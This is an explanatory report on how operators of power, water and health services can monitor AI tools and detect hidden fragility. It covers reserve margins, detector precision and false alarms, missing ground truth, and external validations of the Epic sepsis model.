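# Performance monitoring and accountability for AI in critical infrastructure: how operators can tell whether AI adds hidden fragility

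## What AI does in essential services

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health care and communications, whose failure would endanger life, safety or the basic working of society. An operator is the organisation that runs one of these services and decides whether to use AI in it. Operators have long used statistical models to forecast demand and plan maintenance. They now also use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, to advise control-room staff, adjust equipment, decide who gets access to a service and allocate scarce resources.

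Performance monitoring means checking whether such a system does its job. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. Both are harder here than in most uses of AI because the days that matter most are rare. A forecasting system can do well on every ordinary day of the year and still leave the service less able to get through a bad storm. Operators will not see this in the daily figures, so the central problem is how to detect it before the storm.

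### From the sensor to the office

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The US standards institute NIST defines it as "programmable systems or devices that interact with the physical environment", together with the devices that manage them. That definition appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. A water company's email server is ordinary information technology, but the controller that starts its pumps is OT, and a fault in that controller can flood a street.

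Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort these systems into levels, from the physical process up to the head office. The agencies use these levels to show where AI fits.

| Level | What sits there | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors | Sensor readings supply the data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A compact, pre-trained model spots anomalies or balances loads on the controller itself |
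| 2: local supervision | The screens and software through which staff watch and steer a process | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that support the whole site, including the "historian", a database of past readings | A model predicts which machines will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems for planning, billing and management | Language models and agents help with business processes |

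Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. The level is a rough guide to how quickly an error can have physical effects. A bad output at level 1 can change a pump's behaviour at once, while a few people would have to miss the error in a bad summary at level 5 before it affected any equipment. However, a wrong maintenance forecast at level 3 may leave a worn bearing in place for months before it fails and causes harm.

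### Predictive models, language models and agents

A predictive model takes in data and returns a number or a category, such as tomorrow's peak demand or the chance that a patient will deteriorate. Staff can often compare the output with what later happened, but not always. For example, if a crew replaces a part because the model flagged it, nobody learns whether the part would have failed.

A large language model (LLM) writes replies to requests in ordinary language. CISA and its partners point out that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. An operator therefore can't tell from a single test how the model will answer next time. Language models can also "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false statements.

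An agent, in the agencies' 2025 definition, is software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions by itself, with or without a language model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* has a narrower definition, limited to systems whose agents rely on language models. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes an early example at a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. Experts there have traditionally prepared data, run simulations and read the results by hand. The agents turn an engineer's request into commands for the simulation software, run the study and summarise the result. The paper presents this as a first step, under human oversight. The agents work on simulations of the grid and do not operate its switches.

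### How far adoption has gone

Health care has the best figures on AI use. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed data on 2,203 hospitals from a 2025 American Hospital Association survey, which had a 55% response rate. They weighted the answers to represent non-federal acute care hospitals nationally. Of these hospitals, 81% used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, which includes language models. The most common uses were drafting clinical notes from recordings of consultations (73%) and predicting inpatients' risks (70%).

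An earlier survey put generative AI at 32% of hospitals in 2024, which implies very rapid growth, but the surveys may not be comparable. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, reported that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their electronic patient records in 2024, while Richwine and colleagues put the figure at 57% for 2025. Hospitals probably did not remove that much software in a year. A change in the questions or in the mix of respondents seems more likely, and either could also distort the generative AI trend.

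In 2024 data reported by Healthcare Dive, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluated its accuracy, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after deployment, so about one in five did not. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several entities were accountable for the evaluation, which may mean that the review is thorough or that no one in particular is responsible for the result.

The evidence for energy is broader but less specific. About 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the European Union used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with 20% of companies overall and generally under 12% in transport and storage, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The 20% figure covers enterprises with at least ten employees, and national rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite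 steady improvement* (2025). In the United States, between 17% and 20% of businesses surveyed from December 2025 to May 2026 had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which gives no separate rate for utilities. The American figure counts AI use "in any business function" and the European figure also counts any use, so neither distinguishes a utility that drafts letters with a chatbot from one that uses a model to set pump speeds.

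Evidence on AI use is thinnest for water utilities. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* reported in 2023 that 12 of 49 randomly selected large US utilities had used some form of AI, and that the uses were experimental, manual or partial. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 15% to 38%. More recent surveys are larger but do not measure how many utilities use AI in their operations. In the American Water Works Association (AWWA)'s *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026), 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% said they had no policy governing AI use. The 2,171 respondents were volunteers, about two-thirds of them from utilities, according to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA’s State of the Water Industry report*.

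### Four roles, by what a wrong output does

To judge how dangerous AI is in essential services, it helps to ask what happens when its output is wrong. Adoption rates are a poor guide because they only count tools. Grouped by the consequences of an error, AI systems fall into four roles: adviser, controller, gatekeeper and allocator.

An advisory AI tool gives staff a forecast, a warning or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that gives the Texas grid operator's control-room staff recommendations in real time. Richwine and colleagues found that 41% of hospitals use predictive AI to recommend treatments. A wrong recommendation does harm only if someone follows it, but once staff rely on warnings, a missing one does harm too.

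An AI controller adjusts equipment directly, without a person approving each step. If its output is wrong, the equipment takes a wrong physical action, and the damage depends on how far that action goes before a hard limit, an alarm or a person stops it.

An AI gatekeeper decides whether to admit a person or a request. It can admit someone it should refuse, or refuse someone who is entitled, which is called a false rejection. Each false rejection affects one person, so it is hard to see in overall figures. If a benefits office wrongly turns away 50 of 100,000 claimants, its totals will barely change, and those 50 may have no easy way to be heard.

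An allocator decides who gets how much of a limited resource, such as water in a drought, power in a shortage, or nurses' time. When it gives one district too much, another gets too little, so the total delivered can be exactly right even when it is badly divided.

A model's role depends on how the operator uses its output, so the same model can have more than one role. For example, 59% of US hospitals use software to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care. If a clinic follows up every patient who scores above a certain level, the model is a gatekeeper, and an inflated score for one patient does not affect whether others get follow-up care. If the clinic has 50 places and gives them to the patients with the 50 highest scores, the model is an allocator, and the same error can take a place from another patient.

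Roles can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose a tool recommends pump schedules 1,000 times a month and is wrong 1% of the time. Staff check every recommendation and catch 80% of the errors, so of ten bad schedules two reach the pumps. Now suppose that after a quiet year they check only one recommendation in ten. They catch, on average, 0.8 of the ten errors, and about nine reach the pumps. In general,

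wrong actions = N × e × (1 − c × d)

where N is the number of recommendations, e the error rate, c the share that staff check and d the share of errors they catch when they do check. As c falls to zero, the result becomes N × e, which is what the operator would get by connecting the tool directly to the pumps. The adviser has become a controller. Its accuracy is unchanged and the procedure still has a person pressing "approve".

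The number of rejected recommendations is the obvious record to check, but it is misleading here. In this example, staff reject eight recommendations a month when they check everything and fewer than one when they check a tenth, so a manager could easily conclude that the tool has improved. CISA and its partners warn of the same decline in oversight, in which staff rely too heavily on automation, pay less attention and lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. They give reasons for expecting this but no measured case, so we can't tell from their warning how common it is or how fast it happens.

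### The joint guidance of December 2025

The fullest official advice on AI in OT is that joint guidance, which CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025. The others are the US National Security Agency and FBI and the cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under the disclaimer, every action in the guidance is voluntary and existing legal duties are unchanged. The agencies also set fairness and bias aside, so the document is much more useful on advisers and controllers than on gatekeepers and allocators.

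Its four principles are to understand AI, to consider its use in the OT domain, to establish governance and assurance frameworks, and to embed oversight and failsafe practices. Under the second, the agencies want operators to ask whether an established, simpler technology would meet the need before they buy anything more complex.

Several of the ten risks the agencies list bear directly on fragility. One is drift, in which a model can lose accuracy because its input data differ from its training data or because the operator changes the process around it. Another is dependency, the over-reliance described above. A third is complexity, because each AI component adds ways for the whole system to fail and makes faults harder to trace.

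A detector that is right about 98% of healthy equipment can still produce mostly false alarms, and staff may start to ignore it. For example, a detector might monitor 1,000 pumps, five of which have a developing fault. If it catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy pumps, staff receive about 20 false alarms and four real ones, so about five call-outs in six find nothing. The agencies therefore tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real faults.

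The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because they may be unreliable and can give staff invented information. Better models could weaken that argument but would not remove it, because an operator would still need evidence of how often a given model fails in its own plant, and the agencies note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that OT requires.

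Six of the nine agencies returned to the subject in May 2026 with the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They suggest that organisations consider lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes, before turning to agents. According to TechInformed, they also advise against giving agents broad access to critical systems and recommend starting with low-risk tasks.

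In their 2025 advice, CISA and its partners ask operators of AI systems already in service to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log inputs and outputs with timestamps. The log should identify the AI separately so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff and other machines. CISA and its partners also ask operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for instance when outputs fall below a required standard of performance or safety. Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop.

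The agencies leave operators to set the thresholds. The closest they come to giving numbers is a fictional case in which a company considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The case requires reliable detection of failures, but the only risk they name is replacing equipment too early. If the tool worked well and the company cut back manual inspections as a result, downtime and costs would fall, perhaps by enough to meet the targets, but the site would lose some of its ability to notice a fault unlike any in the model's training data.

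## What hidden fragility is

To test for a weakness like the one in the agencies' generator example, an operator has to name a service, a stress and a loss. A service is fragile to a stress if its loss grows faster than the stress does.

Suppose a town has a water tank that lasts eight hours when the pumps stop. Residents still have water throughout an outage of eight hours or less. A 12-hour outage leaves them without water for four hours and a 16-hour outage for eight, so making the outage a third longer doubles the time without water. The same town may cope well with a burst main, so calling a service "fragile" means little without naming the stress.

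### Why averages understate the loss

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, put this idea into mathematical form. One of their examples is a coffee cup, which survives thousands of small knocks and breaks in a single fall. If L(s) is the loss from a stress of size s, then for a fragile object and any n greater than 1,

L(n × s) > n × L(s)

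A loss curve that starts at zero and bends upwards has this property. Mathematicians call such a curve convex.

Convexity makes it risky to plan with averages. In Taleb and Douady's example, a government expects unemployment of 9% and forecasts a budget deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If unemployment is equally likely to be 8% or 10%, it still averages 9%, but the average deficit is 312.5 billion. The forecast is 112.5 billion too low because it ignores the variation in unemployment.

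The full definition sets a threshold beyond which an outcome counts as bad, then adds up the outcomes past it, weighting each by its size and probability. Fragility is the rate at which this total grows as the spread of bad outcomes widens. The definition includes size because two services can fail equally often, but one can fail much more severely.

By the same reasoning, an operator can test for fragility by raising the stress, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the changes in loss. Taleb and Douady suggest trying this with airport traffic. If 10% more traffic lengthens journeys by much more than 10% less traffic shortens them, they call the system "overoptimized". They say the test outperforms conventional stress testing, but it can only find a bend within the range of stress it covers. For the town's tank, comparing three-, four- and five-hour outages would show no loss, so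 an operator has to push the stress well past anything in the recent record.

Taleb and Douady also explain why fragility is often hidden. A cup that took significant damage from every small knock would have broken long ago, and people notice and fix frequent losses in a working service. Only a rare, large shock tends to expose the weaknesses that remain. Hidden fragility is therefore a loss of ability to withstand unusual conditions, where measurements from ordinary operation do not show the loss.

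### A better forecast and a smaller reserve

Every service has some stress that would defeat it, so the fact that a service with AI can fail proves nothing about the AI. To find out whether AI *introduces* fragility, an operator has to compare the service with its baseline, which is the way it was, or would be, run without AI. The comparison has to use the same stress for both:

added loss = loss with AI − loss at baseline

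If the added loss is zero or negative on ordinary days and positive under an unusual stress, AI has introduced hidden fragility.

Suppose a grid operator keeps generators in reserve in case demand exceeds its forecast. It sets the reserve at three times the standard deviation of its forecast errors, which measures how widely they spread. With the old forecasting method, the standard deviation is 100 MW, so the reserve is 300 MW. An AI forecast cuts the standard deviation to 70 MW, so the operator cuts the reserve to 210 MW. In a rare cold snap, either method would forecast 280 MW too little demand. The old reserve would cover that error, but the new one would fall 70 MW short.

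| Conditions | Old forecast misses by | AI forecast misses by | Shortfall: old forecast, 300 MW reserve | Shortfall: AI forecast, 210 MW reserve | Shortfall: AI forecast, 300 MW reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 MW | 70 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult day | 200 MW | 140 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold snap | 280 MW | 280 MW | 0 | 70 MW | 0 |
| Worse cold snap | 350 MW | 350 MW | 50 MW | 140 MW | 50 MW |

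The service became more fragile because the operator responded to the improved AI forecast by keeping a smaller reserve. The last column shows that the forecast did no harm by itself.

No one would have seen the danger in the daily figures. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a reserve of three standard deviations falls short about once in 740 forecasts, whether the standard deviation is 100 MW or 70 MW, so the cut appears to add no risk. On the same assumption, the AI forecast would be at least 280 MW too low about once in 32,000 forecasts. But those odds are based on ordinary days, and errors in a cold snap may not follow them.

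Whether the smaller reserve is enough depends on how much of the AI's everyday improvement carries over to the cold snap. The AI cut typical errors by 30%. If it had also cut the cold-snap error by 30%, that error would have been 196 MW and the smaller reserve would have covered it. A 25% cut, to 210 MW, would have been just enough. An operator that wants to shrink its reserve therefore needs to know how the AI performs in extreme conditions, which an average error doesn't show.

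### Related terms

People who write about risk use several neighbouring words, and not always consistently. The grid example helps to separate them.

| Term | Meaning | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | Outputs are far from the truth | The old forecast has larger typical errors than the AI forecast |
| Unreliability | A system often fails in normal use | The forecasting software crashes twice a week |
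| Brittleness | A model gets abruptly worse outside the conditions it was built for | The AI forecast's error jumps to 280 MW in the cold snap |
| Lack of robustness | A service can't keep working under a given stress | The 210 MW reserve can't cover a 280 MW miss |
| Lack of resilience | A service can't absorb a shock, recover and adapt | Restoring power takes three days instead of three hours |
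| Fragility | Loss grows faster than the stress | With the 210 MW reserve, a miss of 350 MW instead of 280 MW is 25% larger and doubles the shortfall |

The wording for resilience follows *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026). The table treats robustness as pass or fail, whereas Taleb and Douady define it as an upper limit on fragility over a range of stresses.

Brittleness is a property of the model, while fragility is a property of the service, and either can occur without the other. An operator with a large enough reserve can use a brittle forecast without making the service fragile. Robustness can also be misleading. Taleb and Douady point out that a bridge or a bank's balance sheet that withstands stress up to a set level and then collapses is especially exposed to mistakes about how large the stresses can get.

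### The case that optimisation removes slack

The reserve example is invented, but it follows a general argument that optimisation makes services fragile:

1. Slack, such as spare generators, stock, time or staff, costs money every day and is needed only on a few.
2. Better forecasts and schedules let an operator meet its usual targets with less slack.
3. Operators therefore cut it.
4. Some of the slack they cut was also protecting the service against stresses that nobody had planned for.
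5. So the service does at least as well as before under expected stresses, and worse under others.

*Normal Accidents*, Perrow's book on high-risk technologies, supports the idea that slack gives unplanned protection. It distinguishes loosely coupled systems from tightly coupled ones. In a loosely coupled system, staff can delay a step, change the order or use another method, and some of the buffers are there by luck. A tightly coupled system allows no delays, has little slack in supplies, equipment or personnel, and has only the buffers that somebody designed in. The 300 MW reserve was partly a lucky buffer. The operator held that much because its forecasts were poor, and it happened to be enough for a cold snap the rule was never meant to cover.

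*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a change in one part of a tightly coupled system quickly affects the others, so that a problem staff could have contained in a looser system escalates before they understand it. Organisations still build such systems, according to the paper, because tight coupling often allows more functionality and efficiency.

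Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses a simple model to study the effect of optimisation. Each site on a 32 by 32 grid is either empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one site, and if there is a tree there, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The aim is to have as many trees as possible left after the fire. The designer knows where sparks are likely and leaves lines of empty sites as firebreaks, placed closer together where sparks are more common. In the best layouts, an average of more than 90% of sites still hold trees after the fire, and fires are much smaller than in a randomly planted forest of the same density.

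That performance depends on the designer correctly predicting where sparks will land. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, they also hit the large unbroken stands of trees, and in one case Carlson and Doyle worked out, large fires became more common than small ones. A single tree in the wrong place can also carry fire across a break. Small changes like these do not affect the pattern of fires in a randomly planted forest. Carlson and Doyle say the model does not realistically represent any particular system, but they see the same combination in power grids, which withstand most disturbances and occasionally suffer huge cascading failures from small ones.

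Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI handles uncertainty that resembles its training data but does poorly with surprises that go beyond it, such as cascading failures. If so, an operator that lets AI set its margins will get ones suited to the stresses in that data.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that operators will cut their slack. Perrow, and Carlson and Doyle, wrote long before operators used machine learning in this way, so their work can't show how often this happens. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that boards, executives and investors are pushing adoption, and that this leaves less time for testing. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and so has an interest in the warning. Pressure to adopt AI also doesn't show that operators are cutting their reserves.

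Staff are also a form of slack. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. The remaining staff may also lose the manual skill to do so. They add that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A power shortage could therefore disable the AI tool an operator was using to manage it. That would be a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason.

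Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they are still struggling to contain. The comparison illustrates the danger of depending on a technology before understanding it, but it fits lost margin less well, because a cold snap can use up the margin without any attack. More usefully, they expect changes to become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into these systems. Reserves are also hard to restore late. If an operator has closed the power station that supplied its last 90 MW of reserve, it can't reopen the station during the cold snap. Pendleton and colleagues write that today's choices will decide whether infrastructure "emerges stronger rather than more fragile".

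### How AI can strengthen a service

An operator can keep part of an improvement as a safety margin. The grid operator could have cut its reserve to 280 MW, saved the cost of 20 MW and still got through the cold snap. Carlson and Doyle describe a common engineering strategy of accepting slightly less than the peak yield in return for protection against design flaws and unexpected sparks. A later analysis of their forest model, *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, reaches a similar result with a design that prioritises avoiding total ruin over achieving the best average. That design is more robust than the fully optimised one even if the optimiser makes no errors.

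The operator in the example knew only afterwards that 280 MW was the right number. A real operator would have to choose the number in advance, but could do so without predicting every cause of trouble. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which help no matter what sinks the ship. They think Perrow was too pessimistic in concluding that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, because he considered only redundancy as a remedy and designers can also loosen the coupling. Their main example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. An AI scheduling tool could work within similar spacing rules, as long as the operator doesn't let it reduce the spacing to fit in more traffic.

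AI can also add margin by finding faults early. Sharma and Pursiainen list fault detection and predictive maintenance among AI's main benefits. For example, a pumping station may need one pump and keep a second on standby. If a fault in the standby pump goes unnoticed for 60 days, the station has no working spare for that whole time. A detector that finds the fault in ten days cuts the time without a spare by five-sixths.

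Extra safeguards can also cause accidents because they add complexity, as Perrow argues. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, in which a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A fault detector that only alerts staff carries much less of this risk than one that can shut down a pump.

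### When the baseline is worse

Sometimes the older method is the one that fails under unusual stress. The best recent evidence comes from weather forecasting, which many other operators rely on. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI systems with the main European physics-based system, which simulates the atmosphere many times to produce a range of possible outcomes. The study tested them on temperatures over land in 2022 and counted a temperature as a record if it beat the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day.

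Depending on how far ahead the forecast looked, 39–45% of the records were hotter than anything in the physics-based range, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the AI systems. The AI's advantage also held up in extreme conditions. On the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts, WeatherNext 2 did 23% better than the physics-based system at predicting unusually hot conditions (the top tenth for the place and season) three days ahead, and 24% better at predicting records. This carry-over from ordinary to extreme conditions was missing in the grid example.

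The choice of baseline matters here too. Most forecasting centres statistically correct the raw output of physics-based systems before issuing it. After one widely used correction, the physics-based system missed only 9–16% of the records, about as few as the AI. The AI still had a better Brier score, which the correction improved by only 14% for forecasts of records, and the corrected system predicted records too often. Even so, an operator that compared the AI with the raw output would have greatly overestimated how many missed records the AI would prevent.

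An earlier evaluation by Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that this came from the kind of model tested, not from a general failure of AI. Each model gave a single forecast, and training pushed that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, which flattens the peaks. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four AI systems that give a range of outcomes. These beat the physics-based system on record heat and cold at almost every lead time, and for heat their advantage grew as the margin over the old record widened. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and lead times lengthened.

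Both teams' main results cover a single year, and they measured forecasts rather than the service the public receives. A grid operator would have more reason to trust an AI forecast in a record heatwave than in a record windstorm. It would still have to check how its own model predicts electricity demand at temperatures higher than any in that model's data.

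## What to measure: model scores and service outcomes

Operators usually judge a model by a score that compares its outputs with the right answers, but the public cares about the service outcome, such as whether water comes out of the tap. A model with a better score can produce a worse outcome, because many scores count every error equally and none measures what staff do with the output.

Suppose a water company has 100 burst pipes a year. Ninety-five are small and would each lose a million litres if not detected early, and five are large and would each lose 50 million. Detector A catches every small burst but no large ones. Detector B catches all five large bursts but only 60 of the small ones. A scores better because it finds 95% of bursts to B's 65%, but the bursts it misses lose 250 million litres, compared with 35 million for B.

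The outcome also depends on what happens after the alarm. If the company's crews can repair only ten pipes a week, a detector that finds twenty a week may save little more water than one that finds ten.

### Four measures of a detector

A hypothetical fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 hours, so a million hours include 100 with the fault and 999,900 without it. A detector raises an alarm in 99% of the hours with the fault and in 1% of the hours without it.

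| Measure | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Faults flagged ÷ all faults | 99 ÷ 100 = 99% |
| False alarm rate | Healthy hours flagged ÷ all healthy hours | 9,999 ÷ 999,900 = 1% |
| Precision (or positive predictive value) | Faults flagged ÷ all alarms | 99 ÷ 10,098 = about 1% |
| Calibration | Share of cases with predicted risk p in which the event occurs = p | Of the hours given a 20% risk, 20% have a fault |

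Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real, although the detector looks excellent on the first two measures. Precision is low because the fault is so rare. If the fault occurred in 1 hour of every 100, half of the same detector's alarms would be real. To reach that precision with the rarer fault, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% of hours, compared with 99% for this one.

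A control room with 50 of these detectors would get about 12 false alarms a day and a real one roughly every eight days. At 15 minutes per alarm, staff would spend three hours a day checking false alarms. If they start checking only half the alarms, their chance of catching a real fault falls from 99% to about 50%, while every figure in the table stays the same.

Calibration matters most when an operator plans around the predicted risk itself. A model can correctly rank pumps from most to least likely to fail and still predict an average risk of 2% when the actual average is 10%. A company with 100 pumps would then budget for two failures and have about ten.

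### Why the right answer may never arrive

To calculate any of these measures, an operator needs ground truth, the outcome or fact that later shows whether an output was right. Often this comes too late to be useful. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well it predicts survival at five days. The hospital would learn of trouble sooner, but it could miss a problem that affects only later deaths.

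Acting on an alarm can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose 100 of a company's pumps would fail this month without servicing. A model flags 80 of them, along with 20 healthy pumps, so its sensitivity and precision are both 80%. Crews service every flagged pump and prevent 60 of the failures. The company then records 40 failures, 20 of which the model had flagged. The model's sensitivity now appears to be 50% and its precision 20%, and both would fall further if the crews prevented more failures.

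*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations of a medical model. When the model's alarms raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and measured precision by about 65%, though the model had not changed. A hospital that trusted those figures might stop using a tool that was saving lives.

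Sometimes an operator never finds out what its model missed. A benefits office that refuses a claim may never learn that the claimant was entitled. A water company that digs only where its model predicts leaks will not find the leaks under other streets. If it trains the next model on its digging records, that model will probably miss leaks in the same places.

### Ways to recover the evidence, and what they cost

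Random audits cover cases that nobody would otherwise inspect. If a company has 10,000 pipes that its model did not flag, it can inspect 200 of them at random. Finding two leaks would suggest about 100 in the whole group, but with so few leaks found, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 360. Narrowing that range would take many more inspections, nearly all of which would find nothing.

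When staff act on a model's prediction, they can change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. An operator can get around this by withholding the model's output for a small random group and comparing outcomes. Ansari and colleagues accept that this measures performance accurately but raise an ethical problem, which is that once staff rely on a tool, the people in the comparison group may get worse care. Operators can avoid much of this problem by switching the tool on at different sites in a random order. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial of this kind by Scott and colleagues, who tested a visible alert for septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection. The main measure of early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other, so the alert made practically no difference.

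The same review describes a comparison by Gallo and colleagues that is easier to run. The hospital alert they studied prompted nurses and doctors to meet about any patient whose risk score passed a threshold. The researchers compared patients just above and just below the threshold, who are nearly alike, and found that the alert cut the share who needed escalated care by 10.4 percentage points. The study didn't require taking the tool away from anyone, but its result applies only to patients near the threshold.

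Independent sensors give an operator evidence that does not come from the model. A flow meter downstream shows whether a pump is delivering water, whatever the fault detector reports. A second detector can also confirm alarms. If it is as good as the one in the table and its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, acting only when both sound an alarm raises precision from 1% to about 50% and lowers sensitivity only from 99% to 98%. The operator has to buy, calibrate and maintain the extra equipment, and gains much less if the same dust or power fault disrupts both sensors.

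Ansari and colleagues instead propose a statistical correction that estimates how many events would have occurred without the model. It recovered the true figures in their simulations. But to use it, the operator needs to know how well the preventive action works. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for alarms that update every few minutes.

### The Epic sepsis model

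A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-documented case of a model whose performance score depended on how people calculated it. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, which is a test on different patients by people other than the developer. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It therefore detected 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised an alarm in 17% of stays without sepsis (its false alarm rate), and 12% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Of the 843 patients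 with sepsis that it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians.

The team also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Epic had identified them from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, which left out the sepsis that clinicians missed.

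Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alarm threshold, suitable for a rapid response team, and that a higher one would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do that, but the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

A deeper problem is that much of the model's apparent skill came from flagging patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge, but it fell to 0.62 using only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 using only scores from before clinicians ordered tests or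 treatment for it.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. When they set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the first version. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would occur within 12 hours.

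The site with the highest AUROC did not have the highest precision. MetroHealth in Cleveland had an AUROC of 0.92 and a precision of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher precision, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, since the model is unreliable for them. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the published scores don't measure how well the alarm works for them.

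The study counted a case of sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. It therefore missed untreated sepsis, and an alert that prompted those orders could make its own prediction more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that any such effect of the alerts was small.

Hospitals can avoid that problem by running a model silently, with its scores hidden from staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did this with the untuned second version at three Boston-area hospitals and scored the same data in two ways. The AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score, with six false alerts for every true one. It was 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour,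 as staff would see them, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, an early false alarm could silence a later alert that mattered, and the AUROC fell to 0.53.

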